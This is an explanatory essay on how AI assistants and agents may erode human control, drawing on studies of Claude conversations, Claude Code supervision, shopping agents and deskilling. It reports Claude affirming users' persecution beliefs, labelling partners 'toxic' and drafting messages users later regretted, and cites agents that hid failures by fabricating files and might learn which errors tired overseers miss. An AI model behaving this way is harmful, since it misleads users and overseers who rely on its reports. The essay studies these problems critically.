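Judge Boasberg treated what people watch as the best evidence of what they want. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC’s Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*, the court thought that users' survey complaints about Meta's apps mostly reflected bad press. The court concluded that Meta had moved from friends' posts to strangers' videos because users preferred the videos, and that it was "giving its customers what they want".

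Pixel Envy's *Meta Prevails in U.S. Antitrust Case* doubts this, because Meta's evidence probably measured the quantity of use more than its quality. The judge had a point about surveys, since people often say they want things they then ignore. Gomez-Uribe and Hunt observed the same at Netflix, where customers asked for as much choice as possible but responded better to a few good suggestions. They argued that Netflix's revenue is a fair measure of its value to members, because anyone can easily cancel. This argument is weaker for a free app, whose users never have to decide whether another month is worth the money. Even for Netflix, Zielnicki and colleagues decline to make precise claims about whether viewers gain from its recommendations.

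A randomised experiment can use viewing records to measure quite precisely how much a recommender changes what people do. The records are much less useful for measuring effective control, because people with very different amounts of it can leave the same record. For example, two women might each take eight of every ten programmes from Netflix's first row. One keeps a list of films she wants to see and uses the row because it usually contains something from the list. The other hasn't thought of a film for herself in years. If the recommendations got slightly worse, the first woman would go back to her list, while the other might not notice. Netflix could tell them apart by hiding the rows for a fortnight and then asking each whether she was glad she had watched what she found.

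## Whether assistants and agents deepen the handover

Netflix viewers who never browse past the first row can still see that there is another, but people who ask an assistant what to watch and get one title see no alternatives unless they ask for them. Visible alternatives give people some protection, and they probably helped the shoppers in Banker and Khetani's experiments who ignored a bad recommendation.

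An assistant can also leave her better informed than a list would, because she can ask why it chose that title or what speaks against it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research suggesting that chat services tend to discourage such questions, typically by giving one authoritative answer in an agreeable tone, which removes the friction that makes people think for themselves. The paper also distinguishes search engines, whose results a user evaluates, from agents, whose actions she authorises. She can evaluate ten results by reading them, but to authorise an action sensibly she would need to know what else the agent could have done.

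### What people let Claude decide

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, in one week of December 2025. Two of the four researchers also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. The paper calls a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not really hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

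Their example is a woman deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is worthless scrub, which distorts her view of reality. It might talk her into putting jobs above wildlife although she cares more about wildlife, which distorts her value judgment. Or she might let it write her letter to the council, and the letter might not express her view, which distorts her action.

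This definition concerns outcomes more than abilities. Sharma and colleagues don't count someone as disempowered merely because she relies on GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. Effective control also requires her to notice when a system's advice gets worse.

Transcripts rarely reveal what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for distortion. Doctors have similar potential influence over patients and usually use it well. One Claude model discarded conversations that were purely technical or showed malicious intent. A stronger one then rated the rest from none to severe on each kind of distortion. For actions, asking "should I send this now?" counts as mild, regularly handing over significant but separate decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life is severe. To protect privacy, software grouped similar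 conversations and summarised each group, so the researchers did not read individual chats.

Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates:

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Severe cases are rare, though a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day that could severely distort someone's beliefs. For actions, conversations in which people hand Claude some significant decisions are about fifty times as common as those in which they hand over decisions across their lives, so counting only the second kind would miss most of the delegation.

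The risk depends heavily on the topic. Around 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some distortion. The rate was about 5 percent for health and for society and culture, and below 1 percent for software development, which came up in about 40 percent of all conversations. An assistant with fewer programmers among its users could therefore have a much higher overall rate even if it behaved like Claude.

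In the worst conversations, Claude agreed with users who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. It called users' partners "toxic" or "narcissistic" and told users to leave them. It also wrote complete romantic messages for users to send and told them to wait three or four hours before sending them. Users had usually asked for this help, and few objected to the responses. Anthropic describes people as voluntarily giving up their judgment while Claude obliges them. This is close to how Kaczynski expected people to hand over decisions.

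### Regret, ratings and a rising trend

Sharma and colleagues found signs that people had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent of the conversations (roughly 270). Many of these people had sent a lover or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Some regretted it at once and told Claude so, with comments such as "It wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". In another 0.048 percent (about 720), people seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them. Some had ended relationships or cancelled subscriptions, and most showed no regret. The true numbers are probably higher, since people who regret following Claude's advice have little reason to tell Claude.

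Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion got a larger share of thumbs up from users than average. The share fell below average when there were signs that a user had actually acted against her values or adopted a judgment that wasn't hers, but it stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Ratings can therefore reveal bad advice once it has visibly hurt someone, but not while she still believes it. This is a problem for Davidson's plan to respond once people notice that something is wrong.

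It would be worse if companies trained assistants to earn such ratings. Developers often score an assistant's answers during training with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will like. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant into taking over. They generated 32 answers to each prompt and picked the ones the preference model scored highest. This did not much change the share of disempowering answers, which suggests that training with this model would do little to encourage or discourage Claude from taking over on these prompts.

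Sharma and colleagues also classified more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 percent. Part of the rise is explained by people discussing personal topics more often, but the share also rose within those topics.

Changes in who gives ratings, and why, could still produce such a trend. Suppose 30 of 1,000 rated conversations show potential for distortion, and 400 are complaints about simple mistakes. If a better model makes fewer mistakes and the complaints fall to 100, the same 30 conversations make up 4.3 percent of the total instead of 3 percent, although nobody has become more dependent. Users may also have become more willing to discuss their troubles. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was too gradual for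 that alone to explain it.

The lead researcher, who designed and ran the whole analysis, worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models both took part in the conversations and graded them. The grading model came within one level of a human's rating more than 95 percent of the time. That is a loose test on a four-level scale, because a model that always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation the human didn't rate severe. Anthropic published unflattering results and the classification prompts, so competitors could repeat the work. In a separate pilot, it has given outside academics access to data and agreed not to block findings it dislikes, though it can review their work for accuracy, privacy and confidential information.

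The study also has no comparison group, which is a harder problem. Some people ask a sister what to text an ex-boyfriend and send exactly what she dictates. To know whether assistants deepen the handover, we would need to know whether Claude's users would make more of their own decisions without one or just take them to someone else. Sharma and colleagues recommend randomised trials and interviews for future work.

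They also suggest how these private failures could contribute to the loss that Kulveit and colleagues describe. People will compete with others who use AI before they have to compete with AI working alone. If teams of people and AI win because they are faster, but their work doesn't reflect the values of the people in them, the economy could drift from human values while people still hold the jobs. None of the data tests this. The researchers accept that gradual disempowerment could also happen without anyone being misled.

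### A vacuum cleaner bought by an agent

An adviser leaves the final decision to the user, while an agent can make that too. Suppose a man tells a shopping agent to buy him a quiet vacuum cleaner for under £200. The agent has to decide what "quiet" means, how much suction he would give up for it, and where to look. Its choice of sites may be limited. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers differ on how far they let agents into their sites, and that Amazon blocks outside ones. The best machine for him may be on Amazon, and he may never learn that his agent couldn't look there.

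The agent then chooses which reviews to rely on, how many models to compare and when to stop searching. It may have to choose among three sellers of the same machine, one of them £5 cheaper but slow to give refunds. At the checkout it may choose a delivery date, accept or decline an extended warranty, and open an account in his name. If the machine sells out, the agent either buys a substitute or asks him what to do. Finally, it decides how much of this to tell him, and may report only that it found a highly rated quiet model for £189.

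Some services leave the final click to the user. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Meta's agent, Muse, prepares purchases for approval, while OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet lets eligible users pay through an agent. Approval is useful, especially for catching gross mistakes such as an order for ten vacuum cleaners. But the user can only accept or reject one product after the agent has made all the earlier choices, and can't tell from the price and a photograph whether the agent ruled out a better one.

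The agent may also serve someone other than the consumer. In *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, the law firm Bristows asks what happens if an agent puts commercial incentives ahead of the consumer's interests. British law already covers part of this. According to HSF Kramer (2026), the competition authority has made clear in guidance that consumer protection law applies to what a firm's AI agents do just as it applies to what its staff do, and that firms can face fines. This helps buyers whom an agent has misled, but it is unlikely to help those whose agent, without misleading them, bought something other than the best product available, and they probably wouldn't find out.

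### How many people let agents buy

Many people use AI to shop, but few would let it decide what to buy. Visa Acceptance Solutions (2026) surveyed 5,241 consumers in the United States, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates and found that 48 percent of online shoppers had used some form of AI to research their latest purchase. When Gartner (2026) asked 322 Americans, no more than 11 percent would let AI make purchase decisions even for cheap things such as household supplies.

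People are much more willing to let an AI agent shop for them when they keep some control. In an Accenture survey covered by Chain Store Age, 9 percent would let an agent shop and pay on its own, but 32 percent would let it choose within limits on price and preference if they made the payment themselves. Younger people were more willing to give up control in an Ipsos survey reported by Practical Ecommerce, where 27 percent of Generation Z would let an agent choose and buy without approval, compared with 4 percent of Generation X.

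The right to return purchases makes people modestly more willing to let an agent buy for them. Retail Dive reports that 42 percent of American millennials would let an agent spend up to $250 if they could send the purchase back within a week. Without that right, about a third still would. Most of the organisations behind these surveys sell payment, marketing or consulting services to retailers, so they may have wanted the trend to look strong.

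These figures all describe willingness, and much less is known about what people do. PYMNTS (2026) compared reported use in September and December 2025. The heaviest users increased their average from 25 AI activities to 27, but the growth came from simpler tasks such as shopping lists and travel itineraries. They had not moved much into one-click buying or household budgets. Sellers can't supply the missing data, because a shopper may compare products through an agent and then buy somewhere else. *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that retailers cannot tie agents' visits to purchases.

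Some people may even be pulling back from using AI to shop. In a Bank of America survey that Sataua describes, 72 percent of Americans did not plan to use AI for their holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49 percent a year earlier. The bank asked the same question both times but had no data on what people went on to do. Many of those who didn't plan to use AI gave reasons specific to presents, such as wanting the choice to be personal, so they might still let an agent buy their washing powder.

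In a survey by the marketing company Omnisend, cited by Practical Ecommerce, 56.4 percent of shoppers said they always or usually double-checked AI recommendations before buying. They may have overstated this, and "double-check" could mean anything from reading independent tests to glancing at the star rating. Banker and Khetani's shoppers often followed plainly bad advice, which is another reason for doubt. To check an agent's choice of vacuum cleaner properly, a buyer would have to repeat much of the search, which would defeat much of the purpose of using an agent.

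### How programmers supervise an agent

Programmers have handed much more over to agents than shoppers have. Anthropic reports that users of Claude Code, its agent for writing and changing software, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how they supervise it.

By default, Claude Code asks permission before each action, but users can let it approve everything automatically. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used automatic approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was above 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is stopped.

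Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise agents as they gain experience. Beginners who approve each step rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. A less favorable report in The Decoder, a technology news site, stressed that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

The increase looks even smaller given users' reasons for interrupting. In only 32 percent of interruptions did users correct the agent or add missing technical information. In 17 percent the agent was slow or doing too much, and in others the user had enough help to continue alone. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they correct the agent or add information in about 3 percent of turns.

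Whether that figure is good or bad depends on how often the agent makes serious mistakes. If every intervention fixes one, users catch three in four when the agent makes them in 4 percent of turns, but only one in four when it makes them in 12 percent. Anthropic didn't measure how many mistakes users missed, so its data could reflect either a better style of oversight or a partial loss of it. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would require more interruptions however carefully they watched.

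Anthropic's staff provide some evidence for the favourable reading. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. They may have watched less because there was less to correct. These figures don't measure whether they would notice a rare failure.

In a separate sample of nearly a million actions by many customers' agents, a human was involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent on complex ones. People cannot easily approve every step of a long job, so they tend to look least closely at the work that is hardest to understand.

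In Claude Code, the agent partly makes up for this by stopping itself. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This is useful if it stops at the right moments, but users who wait to be asked rely on the agent to judge when they need to look.

Only 0.8 percent of the actions in the larger sample, such as emailing a customer, seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 200 actions would take one or two that nobody can undo, although such actions probably cluster in certain jobs. The rest can be reversed only if someone notices what needs reversing. Programmers can run tests to find out, but Anthropic warns that trust may develop more slowly in law, medicine or finance, where checking the work can take considerable effort.

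The company advises governments against requiring people to approve every action, because this would slow work down without necessarily making it safer. It has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but Mitchell and colleagues, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, agree that constant approval requests tire people until they stop reading what they approve. They are much less confident that experienced users can still step in when it matters.

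### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Their central claim is that "oversight degrades the overseer". Someone who supervises an agent has to pursue her own goal while also following the agent's plan, its use of tools and a long record of its reasoning, which it produces faster than she can read. Since the agent usually does well, she rarely has to act, and her attention drifts. She also gets less practice at the underlying task, so she becomes worse at judging the agent's work. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories and cockpits. She called it an irony of automation that a better machine leaves its operator less prepared for the rare moments when she has to step in.

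Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Both assumptions usually hold, which is why people adopt them. Much of the evidence specific to agents comes from early studies and users' own accounts, and none of it follows the same supervisors over several years.

They also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. A tired supervisor approves a plan because its summary reads well. The developer treats her approval as a sign of good work and trains the next version on it. That version learns to write smoother summaries that leave out awkward details, so she reads even less. An agent might also learn which failures people tend to miss, and the paper cites tests in which agents hid failures by fabricating files. The loop is plausible, but nobody has observed all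 of it. The closest evidence is Sharma and colleagues' test of a preference model, which found no strong push towards taking over from users. That test used conversations, not long tasks in which a tired person approves each step.

The paper proposes six groups of changes, illustrated here with the example of a clerk who supervises an agent that settles insurance claims.

- **Strategic friction:** she records her own decision on a claim before she sees the agent's, so that its answer doesn't anchor hers.
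- **Decision design:** the agent settles claims below £300 by itself and shows her the larger ones in batches, after software has checked the arithmetic.
- **Behavioural monitoring:** her employer watches for signs of fading attention, such as reviews that get shorter while she approves as much as ever.
- **Training and exercises:** she regularly settles some claims without AI.
- **Workload and scheduling:** she takes enforced breaks and rotates between tasks.
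- **Role design:** she knows the work well, and nobody pays her a bonus for the number of claims she approves.

The employer can also plant known errors. If the clerk catches 18 of 20 false claims in January but only 11 of 20 in June, the employer has direct evidence that her oversight has weakened. Researchers could settle much of the argument about Claude Code the same way, by comparing how many planted errors new and experienced users catch.

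Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that these measures have drawbacks. Monitoring a clerk's attention is workplace surveillance, and a manager may use it to judge her performance. She may also learn to satisfy the measure, for example by leaving each claim open for a minute before she clicks. Early evidence also suggests that users dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that authorising a plan while it runs is much harder than judging a list of results, and that agents change too fast for users to catch up. The programmers' behaviour gives the objection some support, since they changed how they worked within a few hundred sessions. But it is unclear whether they adapted well, because the error counts are missing.

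The paper argues that better explanations and logs would help but would not solve the problem, although others expect them to. A supervisor has too little time and attention to read the explanations, and a confidently worded one may even make her less critical.

The most ambitious objection is that aligned AI won't need supervision. Mitchell and colleagues reply that nobody has demonstrated such AI, and that training on the preferences of tired people is a poor way to produce it. If agents became so reliable that a supervisor faced only one serious mistake a year, she would be even less likely to catch it. Supervision might then not be worthwhile for most purchases, though it might still be for payments out of a pension fund.

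The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* makes the related point that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its abilities, so even a very capable agent can stop and ask. That choice matters more for shoppers than for the clerk, because several of the six groups need an employer to organise the breaks, rotations and planted errors. The man buying a vacuum cleaner supervises his agent alone and has only the protections its designer built in. If the designer makes it ask what he means by "quiet" and how much suction he would give up, buying takes him a little longer, and he may well prefer a competitor's agent that doesn't ask.

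## Whether people keep the skills to take decisions back

If a shopping agent that never asks questions starts buying poor vacuum cleaners, its owner can go back to choosing them himself, provided he still knows how. Even if he has forgotten, he may still recognise a bad vacuum cleaner when it arrives and find a better agent. How much control he loses depends on whether he has forgotten how to do the task, judge the agent's work, or find another agent.

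### Doing a task and judging it

A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years may no longer be able to plan a route across an unfamiliar city. But she knows whether she has arrived and roughly how long the trip took. If the app makes her late three times in a week, she can install another in a minute. She has about as much control over where she goes as she had with paper maps, and she gets lost less often.

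Someone who lets software prepare her tax return and has forgotten which expenses she may deduct won't notice if the program misses one. If a rival program gives a different figure, she can't tell which is right, so having a choice of programs helps her very little.

People often learn to judge a task by doing it, so the two skills overlap. Even the driver can recognise only some kinds of bad route. If the app took her four minutes out of her way to pass an advertiser's restaurant, she probably wouldn't notice unless she knew the roads.

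Satellite navigation may well weaken people's ability to find their own way. In 2020 Dahmani and Bohbot reported tests of 50 regular drivers, in which those who had relied on it more over their lives had poorer spatial memory when they navigated unaided. They retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and spatial memory had declined more steeply in those who had used satellite navigation more since the first tests. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance*, cite this study among their evidence that unused abilities fade, but they warn that some of that evidence is correlational and that the causation may partly run the other way. People whose sense of direction is failing have good reason to use the app more. The study also measured how well drivers find their way, and they can lose much of that ability and still control their journeys.

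### Colonoscopies with the AI switched off

Doctors who look for growths in the bowel have to judge what they see, so a loss of that skill would matter more. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on.

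The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months or so before AI was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after, a difference of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). At the earlier rate, doctors would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

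However, the patients and working conditions had also changed. Poland suspended its national screening programme on January 1, 2022, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have hurried, but nobody recorded how long they spent looking. The decline remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex, though this can't correct for unmeasured differences.

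Other results also make a simple loss of skill less likely. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, which could be due to chance, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a smaller share than before they had the AI. The AI may have made up for only half of what they had lost, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

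The doctors had an average of 27.6 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues argue that the skills of such experienced doctors would hardly change in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI, but the same stability makes it doubtful that AI eroded their skills so quickly. Attention can fade much faster than skill, and the researchers suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. If so, a warning and some feedback might restore much of their performance without retraining.

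In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, advised against concluding that AI alone had caused the decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on Okumura and colleagues' separate colonoscopy study, calls the results a "reassuring signal". *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from this class of AI, which complicates the account of doctors coming to depend on it. It says the field evidence for lost skills consists of one contested observational study, a precedent from aviation and some small or correlational findings.

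### Learning with an assistant

Randomised experiments give clearer results, but they mostly test whether people acquire a skill, not whether they lose one they already had. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested mathematics pupils at a Turkish school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* gives the results. Pupils with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without it, then scored 17 percent lower on a test without help. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127 percent but made no difference to test scores.

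Pupils who had used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. A pupil who wrongly thinks she has understood fractions will probably move on to algebra instead of practising them.

AI assistance can also affect adults who already have related skills. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library new to them. Half could use an AI assistant that could write the full solution. All then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27. That is about 15 percentage points, although the paper and Anthropic report a gap of 17. The standardised effect was 0.74, so if scores followed a bell curve, the average programmer without AI would outscore roughly 77 percent of those with it. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster,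 partly because some spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to it.

The largest gap was in debugging, which is the skill of recognising that code is wrong and working out why. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, which may be how they learned. People who had AI used it very differently, and Shen and Tamkin sorted them into six groups:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
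|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write everything | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it until they understood | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The two people in the last row delegated nearly as much of the writing as the four in the first, but learned far more. But the groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more capable or curious programmers may have asked better questions. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone remembered a month later.

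Shorter exercises have had similar results. In one experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading questions. About half of the people had AI help until the researchers took it away. On the last three questions, this group answered 76 percent correctly, compared with 89 percent for those who never had AI. They also skipped more questions, so they may have become less willing to try as well as less able. The sudden change in how they had to work could also explain part of the gap.

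In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people could ask for AI help during the middle phase. Those who asked performed worse after the help was removed than those who hadn't. This is only an association, because people who were struggling had more reason to ask.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which people performed better with assistance but were neither better nor worse afterwards. It also describes a study in which people used AI to verify claims over several weeks. The AI helped them while they used it, but their accuracy on new items immediately afterwards declined from week to week. The second study is the most direct evidence here about the skill of judging, but it is only one study, and boredom may explain the decline.

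The way people use AI outside the laboratory seems to vary as much as it did among Shen and Tamkin's programmers. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Stronger signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement in skill among most users, but not among those who appeared on the rosters of two elite competitions. These competitions forbid AI, so they may select people who use it to practise more effectively, and may also give them a reason to keep practising.

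None of this shows how much skill whole populations are losing. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that experiments can measure learning but involve few people, while companies' usage records cover millions of people but don't show what those people have learned. A firm might therefore see its output rise for years before finding out that its junior staff can't do the work alone.

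### How skills come back

Psychologists have known since Hermann Ebbinghaus's memory experiments in the 1880s that people relearn something faster than they learned it the first time. Margondai and colleagues expect this to hold for abilities that people have handed to AI, but they are concerned about the delay. A pilot who needs a week of practice to recover her skills can't do so in time when the autopilot fails, but a shopper who needs a few evenings to relearn how to compare vacuum cleaners can take that time.

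Pilots also show how unevenly skills fade. In a study published in 2014, Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off various automated systems. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even though many said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If other work is similar, people may keep the routine movements of a task longer than the judgment they need to supervise it.

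There is much less evidence on how well people recover their skills after using AI. Neither the Polish study nor Shen and Tamkin's included retraining to measure how quickly participants caught up. Margondai and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that a design feature, such as making doctors record their own diagnosis first, prevents long-term skill loss.

### A toy example of a service not worth leaving

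How long people take to recover their skills determines how bad a service can get before they leave it. In an example with invented numbers, the manager of a shoe shop decides each month how many pairs to order. At full skill, her orders are worth 100 to the shop and take time worth 30, for a net value of 70. Software places orders worth 90 for a fee of 10, a net value of 80, so she sensibly adopts it.

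Her skill starts at 100, and the value of her own orders equals her skill. It changes each month as follows:

while the software orders: new skill = 0.95 × old skill

while she orders: new skill = old skill + 0.2 × (100 − old skill)

After two years with the software, her skill has fallen to 29. If she then starts ordering again, it reaches 81 after six months and 95 after a year.

Suppose that, after those two years, the software's orders get worse and its net value falls from 80 to 50. A manager with full skill would drop it at once and gain 20 a month. This manager's first month of orders would be worth 29 − 30 = −1, which is 51 less than staying with the software. Her cumulative loss would grow for six months, reaching 141, and she would break even only in the eighteenth month. If the shop's owner judges her on this year's results, she will keep the software, even though she would never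 have adopted it at its present quality.

The table shows how far the software's net monthly value can fall before leaving pays for itself within a year.

| Time spent delegating | Skill left | Value at which leaving starts to pay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 |
| 3 months | 86 | 64 |
| 1 year | 54 | 52 |
| 2 years | 29 | 43 |
| 5 years | 5 | 33 |

The supplier can exploit this by raising its fee or spending less on quality, and it can do so more each year. The manager could protect herself by placing the orders herself every third month, which would keep her skill between about 65 and 72. But while the software was good, she would give up about 45 in each of those months. If she trusts the supplier, she may reasonably decide that this protection is not worth the loss.

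Her other skills can matter more than her ability to do the ordering. If she can find rival software with a net value of 75, she can switch to it without relearning anything. Her present supplier then has to keep its quality up, even if she would do the ordering badly herself. But she has to notice that her present software has got worse and recognise that the rival is better. If she has lost the ability to judge orders, she may go on believing that she gets 80 a month when she gets 50, and never consider leaving.

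### When everyone learns less

The manager could hire someone who still knows how to order shoes, as long as other people have kept learning. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models mathematically what happens if AI gives everyone less reason to learn at the same time.

The model separates general knowledge that is useful to everyone, such as how diseases work, from context-specific knowledge about one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. In an example from the Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), an investor has to understand shares and government bonds as well as her own tolerance for risk.

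The result depends on several assumptions. Context-specific knowledge is worthless without general knowledge. For example, a precise reading of a patient's symptoms is no use to a doctor who doesn't understand diseases. When people make an effort to learn about their own case, they also add to general knowledge, but they don't take this into account because each person's contribution is tiny and benefits others. AI gives advice about individual cases but, in the basic version of the model, adds nothing to general knowledge. General knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes.

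Better advice therefore helps each person today but gives them less reason to learn. Everyone then contributes less to general knowledge, which makes learning about individual cases less useful too, so people learn even less. The AI's advice loses its value, even if it doesn't get any worse, because people no longer have the general knowledge they need to use it.

In the model, the stock of general knowledge changes according to this rule:

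1 / next stock = 1 / (present stock + new contributions) + drift

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the stock is 5, people contribute 5 in each period, and the drift that makes old knowledge obsolete is 0.1. The right-hand side is then 1/10 + 0.1 = 0.2, so the next stock is again 5. If contributions permanently halve to 2.5, the stock shrinks but levels off at about 3.9. Knowledge vanishes only if the shrinking stock keeps discouraging people from learning, so that their contributions keep falling.

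Whether this happens depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people's effort responds to its rewards. The critical value in the basic model is 4, meaning that a 10 percent fall in the reward for effort makes people cut their effort by about 34 percent. Below that value, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but society doesn't get caught in a trap. Above it, knowledge collapses if AI's accuracy passes a certain threshold, or if society starts with too little general knowledge. The critical value depends on the model's details, and would be 8 if contributions to general knowledge grew only with the square root of effort.

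Acemoglu and colleagues don't estimate the elasticity for any real profession. In *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, Kallel and El Louadi (2026) call it the pivotal unknown and point out that professional norms, curiosity and institutional duties can keep people learning. A doctor who must pass regular examinations can't cut her effort as freely as a hobbyist.

Kallel and El Louadi also discuss evidence from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. Activity fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's release, compared with similar platforms that ChatGPT affected less. The drop fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same discussions to private chats and company websites. They may also have spent the time they saved on harder problems, which could add to general knowledge.

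The assumption that AI adds no general knowledge is already wrong in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues find that general knowledge can't collapse completely if AI keeps producing some of it. But more accurate personal advice still lowers the stock of general knowledge, and society could end up with very little. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that generations in their model don't overlap, and argues that including older people alongside younger ones would change its central results. Retired doctors, for example, can teach even when the AI's advice is good.

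The model's most controversial implication is that a regulator might do good by making AI advice less accurate, and might even have to suspend it until people had rebuilt their general knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi consider this politically infeasible. The model's other remedy is to share human knowledge more widely, which raises welfare, encourages effort and makes collapse less likely, without requiring anyone to accept worse advice.

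### When people no longer want the skill back

People rebuild a skill only if they want to. In June 2026, Margondai and colleagues proposed that heavy dependence on AI could end in "preference inversion", in which a person prefers to keep delegating a task, can no longer do it adequately without help, and discounts or denies the loss.

A driver who says she can't read a map and doesn't care meets the first two conditions, but she knows what she has given up. Margondai and colleagues call this kind of choice rational delegation. It is less clear how to classify someone who admits the loss but thinks it trivial, because she may be discounting the loss or judging it correctly.

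The evidence for this theory is only suggestive. The Turkish pupils' overconfidence resembles the denial it describes, but they were wrong about a skill they had never acquired. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, as did about a quarter in the next pilot, despite stricter warnings. Both groups may just have wanted to finish sooner.

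People often object that worries about lost abilities go back at least to Plato, whose Socrates warned that writing would make people forgetful. Margondai and colleagues reply that AI can take over judgment as well as memory or arithmetic, that companies often design it to keep people using it, and that it may learn its users' habits while they practise less. These are reasons to expect a larger effect than calculators had, but they don't show that people will stop wanting their abilities back.

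Margondai and colleagues' broader theory predicts that unaided performance holds up for a while and then drops sharply once someone has delegated enough, whereas most accounts of skill decay predict a gradual decline, as in the shoe-shop example. To test this, they propose following similar people with and without AI for a long period and regularly having them work unaided. Researchers would have to examine each person's results separately, because sharp drops at different times can average out to a gradual decline. If individuals also declined gradually, the predicted threshold would be wrong.

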